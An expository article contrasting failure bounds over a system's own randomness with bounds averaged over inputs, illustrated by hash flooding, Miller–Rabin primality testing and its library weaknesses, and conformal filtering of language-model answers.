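# Probability over a system's own randomness and probability over its inputs

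## What a failure probability is taken over

A failure probability is the chance that a system returns a wrong, late or harmful result. Engineers quote such probabilities for primality tests, encryption schemes, spam filters and chatbots. "Fails at most once in a thousand" could describe any of these, but the randomness behind the figure can come from two places. The program can make random choices, for instance by drawing a secret key when it starts, or its inputs can vary, so that most are easy and a few are hard.

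Researchers in cryptography and randomized algorithms (algorithms that use random numbers as they run) mostly look for bounds that hold for every input, with the probability taken only over the program's own random choices. Statistical learning theory, which covers systems trained on data, mostly gives bounds that hold on average over inputs from some distribution. The difference matters most when an attacker picks the input, since the attacker has no reason to sample from that distribution. Both kinds of bound make sense for language models, because they learn from data and also make random choices as they write. It is much less clear whether anyone could obtain a useful bound for every prompt.

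### Inputs as rows, coins as columns

In computer science, a system's coins, or internal randomness, are the random choices it makes itself, such as picking a seed or secret key, adding noise, or sampling words. The system's results can be laid out in a table with one row for each possible input and one column for each possible outcome of the coins. Each cell is either a pass or a fail, because nothing random remains once the input and the coins are fixed. Here is a small example with four inputs and four equally likely coin outcomes.

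| | Coins 1 | Coins 2 | Coins 3 | Coins 4 | Per-input failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Input B | pass | fail | pass | pass | 1/4 |
| Input C | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Input D | fail | fail | fail | pass | 3/4 |

Each column on its own is an ordinary deterministic program. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo therefore define a randomized algorithm, in one of several equivalent ways, as a probability distribution over deterministic algorithms.

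The right-hand column holds the per-input failure probability, which is the chance, over the coins alone, that the system fails on one fixed input. With x for the input and r for the coins:

p(x) = Pr over r [ system fails on x with coins r ]

The average failure probability weights these row values by how often each input occurs. If μ (mu) is the distribution of inputs, the average is the expected value of p(x) when x is drawn from μ. With all four inputs equally likely, the toy system has an average failure probability of 1/4. Its worst-case failure probability is the maximum of p(x) over all x, which is 3/4, at input D.

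Two sorts of guarantee follow. An every-input guarantee bounds the worst row:

for all x: Pr over r [ system fails on x with coins r ] ≤ ε

A distributional guarantee bounds the average under one distribution:

Pr over x from μ, and over r [ system fails on x with coins r ] ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the small number the designer is aiming for. In the every-input guarantee, "for all x" stands outside the probability, so the input is fixed before the system makes its random choices. In the distributional guarantee, the input is itself drawn at random from μ, so a low failure probability on most inputs can offset certain failure on a few. According to a proposition in the Waterloo notes, the worst-case error equals the largest distributional error over all choices of μ. This is because an average over inputs cannot exceed the error on the worst input, and a μ that puts all its weight on that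 input reaches it. An every-input guarantee is therefore a distributional guarantee that holds for all distributions at once.

There is also a stronger statement, with the quantifier inside the probability:

Pr over r [ there is some x on which the system fails with coins r ] ≤ ε

The every-input guarantee does not imply this one. If the toy table's four failures are moved to the diagonal, input A fails with coins 1, input B with coins 2, and so on. Every row then has a failure probability of 1/4, so the every-input guarantee holds with ε = 1/4. But every column also contains a failure, so anyone who sees the coins before choosing the input can make the system fail every time.

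### How far an average reaches

Suppose a system comes with a distributional guarantee of 0.1 percent. How bad can individual inputs be? Markov's inequality, one of the simplest results in probability, gives the answer. If a fraction q of the inputs (by weight under μ) each fail with probability at least t, those inputs alone contribute at least q × t to the average. So q × t cannot exceed ε, which rearranges to:

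Pr over x from μ [ p(x) ≥ t ] ≤ ε / t

If t is 1, the inequality allows one input in a thousand to fail every time. A service with a billion equally common inputs could therefore always fail on a million of them and still meet the 0.1 percent bound. If t is 0.1, at most 1 percent of inputs can fail a tenth of the time or more. A system could reach either limit but not both, because each uses up the whole 0.1 percent.

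For a particular input x, the same accounting gives p(x) ≤ ε / μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability that x turns up. If ε is 0.1 percent, this bound exceeds 1 and constrains nothing once the input is rarer than one in a thousand, and almost any specific paragraph of text is far rarer than that. Testing on a few thousand random draws from μ gives a decent estimate of the average, but the draws will most likely not include the rare input that an attacker has in mind. Rerunning the system with new coin flips, the standard trick in primality testing, doesn't help either if the input fails for every outcome of the flips.

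### A hash table with and without a secret seed

A hash table stores items under keys, such as the names of the fields in a web form, so that a program can find them quickly. It has m slots, and a hash function turns each key into a slot number. Keys that land in the same slot (a collision) form a list, which the program has to search item by item. A lookup takes a step or two when n keys are spread evenly over about n slots. But if all the keys land in one slot, the table becomes a single long list, and storing them takes on the order of n² operations instead of n, as Aumasson and Bernstein point out in *SipHash* (2012).

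In terms of rows and columns, an input is a whole batch of keys, the coins are any randomness in the hash function, and a cell fails when the batch takes far too long, even though the answers are always correct.

For a long time, many programming languages used one fixed, public hash function, so their table had a single column. Java's, a typical example, multiplies a running total by 31 and adds the code of the next character. Klink and Wälde (2011), in *Efficient Denial of Service Attacks on Web Application Platforms*, showed how easy it is to defeat. The letters "Ey" have codes 69 and 121, which give 31 × 69 + 121 = 2,260. The letters "FZ" have codes 70 and 90, which give 31 × 70 + 90 = 2,260 as well. Swapping one pair for the other anywhere in a string therefore leaves the hash unchanged. Ten such pairs in a row yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different strings with the same hash, and seventeen pairs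 yield more than 130,000. Ordinary field names almost never look like this, so the function works well in ordinary use.

Every fixed hash function, however well designed, performs badly on some sets of keys, according to a lecture from the University of Illinois. If a table has m slots and there are more than m² possible keys, any function must send more than m of those keys to the same slot. Someone who knows the function can, with enough searching, find keys that all go to that slot and insert them.

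Carter and Wegman (1979), in *Universal Classes of Hash Functions*, proposed a way out: draw the hash function at random from a suitable family. The family is universal if

for all keys u ≠ v: Pr over h [ h(u) = h(v) ] ≤ 1/m

where h is the function that the program happens to draw. Again the "for all" stands outside, and the chance is over the coins only.

One such family uses a prime table size m and writes each key as a list of digits x₁, x₂, …, each smaller than m. Each position gets a random multiplier a₁, a₂, … below m, and the key's slot is the remainder of a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … after division by m. Two different keys must differ in some digit, say the first. Once the other multipliers are fixed, the keys collide only if a₁ times the difference of their first digits leaves one particular remainder, and because m is prime, exactly one of the m possible values of a₁ does that. The chance of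 a collision is therefore 1/m for any two different keys. Variants of the construction cover table sizes that are not prime.

With 10,000 keys and 10,000 slots, there are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs of keys. If the hash function is fixed, an attacker can choose keys that all collide, and a program that checks for duplicates as it inserts will make one comparison per pair, about 50 million in all. If the function is drawn at random from a universal family, each pair collides with probability at most 1/10,000. Expected values add even when the events depend on one another, so the expected number of colliding pairs is at most about 5,000, and a given key shares its slot with fewer than one other key on average. These bounds hold even if an attacker chooses the keys, provided the attacker hasn't seen the seed.

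Markov's inequality applies to probability over coins as well as over inputs, so it can turn this expected value into a bound on the failure probability. If a failure means at least 500,000 colliding pairs, a hundred times the expected number, then for every batch of 10,000 keys, at most 1 percent of seeds cause a failure. Tighter bounds hold for particular families. *Analysis of a Universal Class of Hash Functions* proves, for one of Carter and Wegman's classes and a batch with as many keys as slots, that the probability of a given key sharing its slot with more than t others is at most 11/t⁴, or 1/t² where that is smaller. For t = 10, the bound is about 0.1 percent.

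### Hash flooding

Programmers mostly didn't follow this textbook advice. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003), Crosby and Wallach demonstrated the consequences on two versions of the programming language Perl, which used different hash functions, both fixed and public. In half an hour on a 450 MHz processor, they found 46 eight-letter strings that the older version hashes to zero. Any concatenation of these strings also hashes to zero, so combining three at a time gave 46³, or about 97,000, colliding keys. They prepared a similar set of keys for the newer version, then loaded about 90,000 keys from each set into both versions.

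| Target of the keys | Time in Perl 5.6.1 | Time in Perl 5.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1 | 6,506 seconds | under 2 seconds |
| Perl 5.8.0 | under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |

These measured times fill in the input-by-coin table, with a row for each file and a column for each function. Each file is disastrous under one function and harmless under the other. A program that secretly chose between the two functions at random would have made half the attacks fail. But Perl did not choose at random, so everyone running the same version used the same function.

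Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intruders. They made it drop as much as 71 percent of its traffic by sending well-chosen packets at 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem carries.

Eight years later, much of the web was still vulnerable to the same attack. Klink and Wälde examined the common web platforms and found that about 500 kilobytes of form data kept a server running PHP busy for a minute. Two megabytes took up 44 minutes of processor time on Tomcat, a Java web server. oCERT (2011), a group that coordinated the disclosure of security flaws, listed Java, PHP, Python, Ruby and the V8 JavaScript engine among the affected software and called the flaw "practically identical" to the one from 2003. Perl had added a random seed since then, and the 1.9 branch of Ruby also had one.

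PHP's developers responded by capping the number of fields in a request, at 1,000 by default. The cap removes rows from the table, and the 1,000 keys that remain possible can produce at most 499,500 colliding pairs, too few to slow a server noticeably. Klink and Wälde recommended randomizing the hash function, which adds columns and still allows large requests. Limits like PHP's are easy to add and they work, but someone has to think of one for every route by which outside data reaches a hash table.

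### When the attacker learns the coins

The bound for universal hashing holds against an oblivious adversary, who knows the algorithm but picks the input without seeing its random choices. An adaptive adversary picks later inputs after seeing outputs that may reveal those choices. Hash tables are exposed to adaptive adversaries because a program typically draws its seed once, at startup, and uses it for every request until it restarts.

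Crosby and Wallach recommended a universal function much like the one above, a sum of digits times secret multipliers. Aumasson and Bernstein explained how to break it from outside. If the attacker knows one string in the table, looking up another string takes slightly longer when it falls into the same slot, and the attacker can repeat the query until the timing difference rises above the noise. After about as many guesses as there are slots, one string will collide with the known one. Because the function is linear, adding the difference between these two strings to the known string two or three times produces more strings that land in the same slot. More collisions give more equations in the secret multipliers, and with a moderate number of them the attacker can solve for the multipliers.

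Carter and Wegman's theorem still holds, but it covers keys chosen independently of the seed, and the timing leak lets the attacker choose keys that depend on the seed. In terms of the diagonal table, the attacker has found out which column the server is in, and no column was safe even though every row was.

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash to fix this. It is a fast hash function with a 128-bit secret key, and it is meant to be a pseudorandom function, which means that someone who has seen its outputs on many strings they chose still cannot predict its output on a new one. An attacker who can watch the slots can still find colliding strings by trial and error, but gathering n of them takes about n² attempts when the table has roughly n slots, so the damage grows only with the square root of the traffic sent. Carter and Wegman's bound is a theorem that holds regardless of computing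 power, whereas the security of SipHash, like that of encryption, rests on a well-tested but unproven belief.

A secret key helps only if the function uses it well. Python added a seeded hash in 2012, off by default, and Aumasson and Bernstein recovered its 128-bit key from two outputs. The University of Edinburgh's *Hashing Functions* gives a small example of the same problem, with six input keys and a family of two hash functions. Two of the keys collide under both functions, so choosing a function at random doesn't make their collision any less likely.

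Something similar happened in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers and is built on V8. A 2025 update left some constants of a new hash function hard-coded, and attackers could generate collisions without knowing the seed, according to Ubuntu's security notice *CVE-2025-27209* (2025). *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes another gap, which Node.js closed in March 2026. V8 seeded its hashes for ordinary strings, but it hashed strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234", with a separate formula that had no seed. About two megabytes of such strings could hang a powerful laptop for half a minute.

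The new formula had to be reversible because V8 reads the number back out of the hash, which ruled out a conventional cryptographic function. The developers settled for a keyed scrambling of the number and stated their assumptions that the attacker cannot see hash values and that network noise makes timing attacks take too much effort. They therefore assume an oblivious adversary. This seems reasonable for a busy server that limits request size, but Aumasson and Bernstein advised against making exactly this assumption.

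### Where the randomness sits in a language model

A large language model has randomness in several places, and only some of it can serve as coins.

Developers start training a network from random numbers (initialization) and feed it a shuffled sample of text, so another draw would have produced another model. But once training ends, the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) stay the same for every user until the developer replaces them, like a hash function chosen at random once and then shipped in every copy of a program. Even if a developer could prove that, for any given prompt, only one training run in a thousand yields a model that mishandles it, every one of the possible models might still mishandle some prompts, and users can search for them. If the weights are public, the search can run offline, as it did for Perl. So a claim about a deployed model has to treat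 its weights as fixed.

A language model's own randomness comes from token sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the server draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. With the weights fixed, the per-prompt failure probability is the chance, over this sampling, that the response to a particular prompt fails the designer's test. Each call uses fresh draws, so earlier answers carry no information about later draws, and the problem with the hash seed does not arise. A bound that held for every prompt would therefore also hold for an adaptive adversary's next prompt. The adversary could still send many prompts, and over k calls the chance of at least one failure could be as high as k times the bound.

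In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt, so the random choices in one turn affect the next turn's input. An operator can switch off the sampling by always taking the most probable token, in which case each prompt either fails every time or never does.

Carter and Wegman designed their universal hash family so that, for every pair of keys, only a small fraction of seeds give a bad outcome. A language model also samples at random, but its distribution comes from training, which provides no similar guarantee for every prompt. For some prompts, the model may put nearly all of its probability on a harmful reply.

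Server arithmetic can also make a model's output vary, even with sampling switched off. Computers round the results of floating-point calculations, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and a server that processes several users' requests together may change that order. The difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. Nobody designed this variation or knows its distribution, which may depend on how busy the server is, so it would be unwise to base a guarantee on it, even though it looks random from outside.

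Users' prompts are inputs, even if they look random in a log. A developer who samples 10,000 requests from last month's log and finds ten failures can estimate that the average failure probability for that traffic was 0.1 percent. That average could mean that one request in a thousand fails every time, and a user who wants a failure can send such a request on purpose.

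## Primality testing: an error bound that holds for every number

The Miller–Rabin test is the usual way to check whether a large number is prime, and mathematicians have proved that it gives the wrong answer at most a quarter of the time on any input. A whole number above 1 is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself, and composite otherwise. Encryption software needs primes hundreds of digits long, and trying possible divisors would take far too long at that size. Gary Miller published the idea behind the test in 1976, and in 1980 Michael Rabin turned it into a randomized algorithm with a proven error bound.

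### One round of the test

The test works with remainders after division by n, the number under test. Mathematicians write this as "mod n". In this arithmetic n − 1 behaves like −1, because the two differ by exactly n. One round for an odd n goes as follows:

1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, with d odd.
2. Draw a random number a, the base, between 1 and n − 1.
3. Compute aᵈ mod n. If the result is 1 or n − 1, the base passes.
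4. Otherwise, square the result mod n, up to s − 1 times. If n − 1 turns up, the base passes.
5. If n − 1 never turns up, report that n is composite.

A prime passes with every base, so the test can be wrong only about composite numbers. When n is prime, aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem, so the sequence of squares would reach 1 if it ran for s steps. If the square of an entry x leaves remainder 1, then n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product divides one of its factors, so x is either 1 or n − 1. The entries leading back from the final 1 are therefore all 1 unless n − 1 appears, so the sequence either starts with 1 or contains n − 1.

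Rabin's theorem limits how often that happens. For every odd composite n, at most a quarter of the bases from 1 to n − 1 pass:

for all odd composite n: Pr over a [ a passes for n ] ≤ 1/4

The program's randomness is in its choice of base, and the error bound holds for every input n. It doesn't matter who picked n, or why, as long as the program draws the base afterwards.

For n = 221 = 13 × 17, we have n − 1 = 220 = 2² × 55. So s = 2 and d = 55, and the test squares at most once.

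| Base a | a⁵⁵ mod 221 | After squaring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 47 | 220 | passes |
| 137 | 188 | 205 | 221 is composite |

Testing 221 with base 137 proves that it is composite, without revealing its factors, but testing it with base 174 does not. Higgins, in *The Rabin-Miller Probabilistic Primality Test*, tested all 220 bases and found that 221 passes for only six of them (1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220). That is 2.7 percent of the bases, while the theorem allows up to 55, or 25 percent.

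Some composites come much closer to the limit. For 1891 = 31 × 61, 450 of the 1,890 bases pass, or 23.8 percent. This number has the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), where x is odd and both factors are prime. Such numbers are rare, but anyone can construct them, and for large ones the share of bases that pass is almost exactly a quarter.

### Repeating with fresh coins

An error rate of one in four is too high for encryption, but the program can repeat the test. Amplification means lowering a failure probability by repeating with fresh coins and combining the results. Because a report of "composite" is always right, the combining rule is simple: declare n composite if any round does. The program then errs only if n is composite and all k bases pass. The bases are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

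for all odd composite n: Pr [ all k bases pass ] ≤ (1/4)ᵏ = 4⁻ᵏ

Forty rounds give 4⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰, less than one in 10²⁴.

Higgins recounts that Rabin objected to the claim that a number accepted after 50 rounds is prime with probability at least 1 − 4⁻⁵⁰, since a given number either is prime or isn't. The theorem does imply that someone who tests 4⁵⁰ numbers, with 50 rounds each, should expect at most one wrong answer. The share of accepted numbers that are composite depends on where the numbers come from. If an attacker sends only composites, every accepted number is composite, however many rounds are run.

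### When both answers can be wrong

Many randomized algorithms can be wrong whether they answer yes or no, so a single run is not conclusive. The standard remedy is to run the algorithm an odd number of times and take the majority answer.

Suppose each run errs with probability p, below 1/2, on the input at hand, and let S be the number of wrong answers in k runs. The majority is wrong only if S ≥ k/2. For any number λ (lambda) above 1, that is the same as λˢ ≥ λ^(k/2), where the exponent on the left is now the count S. Markov's inequality then gives:

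Pr [ S ≥ k/2 ] ≤ E[ λ^S ] / λ^(k/2)

E stands for the expected value. Each run contributes a factor of λ with probability p and a factor of 1 otherwise, which averages to 1 − p + pλ. Because the runs are independent, these averages multiply, so E[ λ^S ] = (1 − p + pλ)ᵏ. The bound is smallest at λ = (1 − p)/p, where it becomes:

Pr [ majority is wrong ] ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(k/2)

This is a form of the Chernoff bound. Textbooks often give the slightly weaker e^(−2γ²k), where γ (gamma) is the margin 1/2 − p. Either way, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, but the rate depends heavily on the margin. These are the odd numbers of runs at which the sharper bound first falls to 2⁻⁸⁰:

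| Error of a single run | Runs for an error of at most 2⁻⁸⁰ |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 387 |
| 1/3 | 943 |
| 0.49 | about 277,000 |

With one-sided error, a single-run error of 1/4 needed only 40 runs.

Amplification by voting depends on two conditions. First, each run must use independent random bits. Testing 221 forty times with base 174 gives the same wrong answer every time.

Second, the error probability must be below one half on the particular input; a low average over inputs is not enough. If the failures in the first toy table are wrong yes-or-no answers, each run on input D is wrong with probability 3/4. A majority of three runs is then wrong 84 percent of the time, and more runs make it worse. Voting over a language model's samples helps on a given question under the same condition.

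With one-sided error the second condition is milder. Each input needs only a reasonable chance of a correct run, because one correct run is enough. An older test based on Fermat's theorem does not meet even this condition. It checks only whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and some composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass with every base that shares no factor with them. If such a number has only large prime factors, almost every base passes, so a thousand rounds are hardly better than one. Miller–Rabin includes squaring steps to catch these numbers.

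### One list of coins for every input

The diagonal table had a failure in every column. It had four rows, each with a failure probability of 1/4, and 4 × 1/4 = 1. In 1978 Leonard Adleman used the fact that when the number of rows times the failure probability is below 1, at least one column has no failures.

There are at most 2ᵇ inputs that are b bits long. If the algorithm errs on each with probability below 2⁻ᵇ, then a random string of coin flips makes it err on fewer than one input on average. The number of such errors is a whole number, so it must be zero for at least one string. A program with that string built in would be deterministic and correct on every b-bit input. For any algorithm that meets the two conditions, amplification can reduce the error to this level with a number of runs proportional to b.

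With 512 rounds, Miller–Rabin wrongly accepts each 1024-bit composite with probability at most 4⁻⁵¹², or 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. The coins are raw random bits, which the program scales to a base in the right range for n, so the same coin string can be used for every n. There are 2¹⁰²² odd 1024-bit numbers, so the expected number of wrongly accepted composites is at most 1/4. At least three quarters of all coin strings therefore give the correct answer for every 1024-bit number.

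Good strings are therefore plentiful, but the argument doesn't identify one. A developer could draw a string at random and, by adding rounds, make it almost certain to be good, but checking this directly would mean trying about 2¹⁰²² numbers. If the string were bad, every copy of the program would accept the same composites, and an attacker would have years to look for them.

For small numbers the checking is feasible. Number theorists have listed every composite below 2⁶⁴ that passes with base 2, and at least one of the first twelve primes, 2 to 37, exposes each of them. For larger numbers Miller had an explicit list from the start, but its correctness depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, if the hypothesis holds, every odd composite n has an exposing base below 70 (ln n)², where ln is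 the natural logarithm. Eric Bach later reduced the 70 to 2.

That conjecture may no longer be an obstacle. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the part that Miller's list needs, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported that all 175,187 files passed Lean's check and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis from the same release.

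Even so, Miller's list is of little practical use. For a 1024-bit number, Bach's version has about a million bases, while 40 random bases are enough for an error bound of 2⁻⁸⁰. Deterministic tests that need no unproven hypothesis have existed for two decades, but they too are much slower than testing random bases.

### Few rounds for a program's own candidates

A program generates a prime by drawing random odd numbers until one passes the test. Because the program chooses the inputs, their distribution is known, and a guarantee over that distribution is enough.

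Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance proved a very strong one in 1993. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, give it in this form: if a random odd number of b bits has passed t rounds, the probability that it is composite is less than

b^(3/2) × 2ᵗ × t^(−1/2) × 4^(2 − √(tb))

for t between 3 and b/9. With 1024 bits and three rounds, this comes to less than 2⁻⁸⁹. The every-input bound for three rounds is 4⁻³, or one in 64.

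The gap is so large because most composites have very few passing bases. In Higgins's data, 22 of the 29 odd composites from 105 to 195 have only two, 1 and n − 1, which pass for every n. A random draw will almost never produce a number like (2x + 1)(4x + 1), so three rounds are plenty for a program that draws its own candidates, but they are far too few for a number that someone else supplied.

### What the libraries accepted

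Programs sometimes test numbers supplied by others. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel, using a large prime p and often a second prime q that divides p − 1. In the messaging service Telegram, for example, the server supplies these numbers. If q is secretly a product of smaller primes, an eavesdropper who knows the factors can recover the key with much less work, since the work grows with the square root of the largest factor.

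Albrecht and colleagues examined the primality tests in widely used cryptographic libraries and built composites to defeat them. These were some of the results:

| Library | Choice of bases | Composite | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | random, but only 2 rounds from 1300 bits up | 2048 bits | 1 time in 16 |
| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | determined by n | 1024 bits | always, up to 15 rounds |
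| Mini-GMP 6.1.2 | values of x² + x + 41 | 2960 bits | always, up to 101 rounds |
| JSBN 1.4 | random picks from the primes below 1000 | 4279 bits | always |
| Cryptlib | the first primes, at most 100 | 2329 bits | always |
| LibTomMath 1.0.1 | the first primes, at most 256 | 7023 bits | always |

OpenSSL chose its bases at random, but it took its default number of rounds from the average-case bound. The documented error rate of below 2⁻⁸⁰ is correct for random candidates, but a composite of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1) passes each round with probability of about 1/4, so it passes two rounds about one time in sixteen. OpenSSL's own function for checking Diffie–Hellman numbers used this default, although those numbers often come from someone else.

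If a program quietly rejects bad numbers and lets the sender try again, the sender's overall chance of getting one accepted is higher than one in sixteen. Each attempt is tested with fresh random choices, so after fifty attempts the chance that at least one bad number gets through is about 96 percent.

GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, did not use fresh randomness for each test. It restarted its random number generator from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on n. GMP's documentation recommended between 15 and 50 rounds. A suitable composite passes 15 rounds with a probability of about one in a billion, but an attacker could run the same test on many candidates in advance and send only a number that had passed. Albrecht and colleagues narrowed the search to numbers of a convenient form, then found a 1024-bit composite that passed. The search took 33,885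 core-hours, or under two days on 872 processor cores. Versions of the Go programming language before 1.8 seeded their generator with n and had the same weakness.

The other four libraries in the table took their bases from fixed lists. François Arnault had published a method for defeating such lists in 1995. It builds n by multiplying a few primes (three in JSBN's case), chosen so that no base on the list is a perfect square modulo any of them. The sequence of squares then reaches −1 at the same step modulo each prime, and so modulo n. Each base adds a condition on the first prime, and the Chinese remainder theorem combines these conditions into one. The attacker then searches for a first prime that meets the combined condition and for which the other factors are also prime. The attack still works against a longer list, but it produces a larger n.

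JSBN chose bases at random, but from only 168 primes. The attacker's composite number passes the test for all of them, so more rounds don't help. Adleman's argument doesn't make these libraries reliable either, because it requires about 2,140 random bases for 4279-bit numbers, and the 168 smallest primes are too few and weren't chosen at random.

Fooling a primality test doesn't automatically break an encrypted connection. OpenSSL required both p and (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and Albrecht and colleagues could not find harmful numbers that met that condition. For GMP's test with 15 rounds, however, they produced a composite q of 256 bits and a prime p of 2048 bits that would pass a full Diffie–Hellman check. Botan used random bases but offered a quick check with six rounds. A bad q of 160 bits had a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing that check, after which breaking the key exchange would take about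 2²⁸ steps.

The developers' responses, as of 2018, were mixed:

- WolfSSL, which had copied LibTomMath's test, switched to pseudorandom bases and more rounds.
- Bouncy Castle, which had checked p with a single round, replaced that check with a list of approved numbers.
- Botan added rounds and a second kind of test.
- LibTomMath and LibTomCrypt planned to replace their fixed bases.
- OpenSSL's defaults remained weak against chosen numbers, and GMP, Mini-GMP and Cryptlib did not change.
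- JSBN's maintainer did not reply.

For most libraries, Albrecht and colleagues recommended the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test and takes about as long as three Miller–Rabin rounds. No composite below 2⁶⁴ passes it, and nobody has found a larger one that does. But no proof rules out larger ones, and Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that infinitely many exist. The test uses no randomness, so any composite that passes once will pass every time. The developer of Catacomb, a smaller library, switched to Baillie–PSW after reading their paper, even though the old version ran 32 Miller–Rabin rounds with random bases, which has a proven error bound of 2⁻⁶⁴ for every number. Baillie–PSW is faster and may never fail in practice, but for numbers that an attacker chooses I would prefer the test with the proven bound.

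In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson removed the settings that developers had been getting wrong, such as the choice of rounds and bases. The caller supplies only the number to be tested, and the test returns "composite" or "probably prime", with an error bound that holds for every input.

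## Conformal filtering of model answers: a guarantee that holds on average

A language model's answer to a factual question usually makes several claims, some of which may be false. No theorem like Rabin's limits how often this happens. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others introduced in 1999, treats the model as a black box and uses its errors on a sample of checked examples to limit the error rate on new ones.

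In its original form, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted it to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their filter deletes the least certain claims from an answer so that the remaining claims are all correct with the chosen probability. A vaguer answer corresponds to a larger set of labels, and an empty answer, which cannot be wrong, corresponds to the set of all labels.

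### How the filter sets its threshold

The operator first chooses an acceptable failure rate ε, say 10 percent, and collects n calibration questions, with model answers whose claims someone has checked. The procedure is then:

1. Split each answer into separate claims and give every claim a confidence score.
2. For each calibration question, record r, the highest score among the false claims in its answer. If there are none, r is the lowest possible score.
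3. Sort the n values of r and take the one at rank k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold τ (tau).
4. For a new question, keep only the claims that score above τ.

An answer passes if the filter leaves no false claim in it, which happens exactly when its r is at most τ. With 99 calibration questions and ε = 0.1, τ is the 90th smallest of their r values. With fewer than nine questions at the same ε, the rank k is larger than n, and the filter has to delete every claim.

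The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability: every ordering of the n calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. Suppose also that small random numbers break any ties. The new question's r is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the values, and the answer passes if that rank is at most k. Therefore:

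Pr [ the new answer passes ] = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so the filter is barely more cautious than it has to be. The bound holds regardless of how the model works or how good the scores are, but with bad scores the filter deletes many true claims along with the false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by having GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counting how many of those answers contained the claim. They tried the filter on 50 questions from each of three collections. It raised the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80 percent, while deleting around half of the claims. On search queries and math problems, it raised the share of correct answers from about 75 percent to about 90 percent, while deleting about a quarter of the claims for search queries and a tenth for math problems.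 They checked all the claims by hand. Later studies with thousands of questions mostly used language models as checkers. The guarantee then covers what the checker accepts, and the checker can be wrong.

### What the 90 percent covers

The probability in the proof is taken jointly over the calibration questions, the new question, and the model's token sampling, since each answer is one random draw. But an operator calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to every question. If the calibration questions are easy, the threshold is too low, and the failure rate stays above 10 percent until someone recalibrates. Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split their 50 questions in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The results matched the target on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of that spread must come from testing on only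 25 questions.

A PAC bound ("probably approximately correct") separates the chance involved in drawing the calibration sample from the chance involved in drawing future inputs. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ (delta) over calibration samples of size n, the failure rate on future inputs is at most ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). "Probably" refers to the probability over calibration samples, and "approximately" to the share of future inputs that fail. With 1,000 calibration questions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of calibration samples give a threshold that fails on at most 13.9 percent of future questions. Neither ε nor δ limits the failure probability on one particular question.

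### A kept promise with one kind of question always failing

Suppose an operator has a pool of 1,000 questions, 900 about well-known people and 100 about obscure ones. False claims about well-known people always score below 0.6. For each obscure person, the model repeats at least one false claim in almost every answer, so that claim scores above 0.9. The operator shuffles the pool, calibrates on 999 questions and uses the last as the new question. The threshold is the 900th smallest value of r.

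| New question | Calibration questions: well-known | Calibration questions: obscure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known person | 899 | 100 | above 0.9 | always passes |
| Obscure person | 900 | 99 | below 0.6 | always fails |

Exactly 90 percent of new questions pass, as guaranteed, but every question about an obscure person fails. If the operator instead draws the questions independently from a large population with the same proportions, the number of questions about obscure people in the calibration set varies a little, and about 96 percent of new questions about obscure people fail.

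Milder versions of this occur in real data. Vovk calibrated a spam detector for a 5 percent error rate. Across eight random splits of the data, its error rate averaged 3.6 percent on legitimate emails and 9.1 percent on spam. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, generated biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and counted an answer as a failure if more than three false claims remained after filtering. With a single threshold for everyone, the failure rate varied with the number of views of the person's page, and it exceeded the stated level for little-known people.

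### When someone chooses the question

In the toy example, a user who asks only about obscure people gets a false claim almost every time. That user could be an attacker or someone researching their family history. Neither needs to see the threshold or the calibration data, so even an oblivious adversary defeats the guarantee. Sampling a new answer is unlikely to help, because the false claim scored highly by appearing in nearly every sample.

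The proof's first step fails for a question that someone picked. Such a question is not exchangeable with the calibration questions, so its r need not be equally likely to take every rank.

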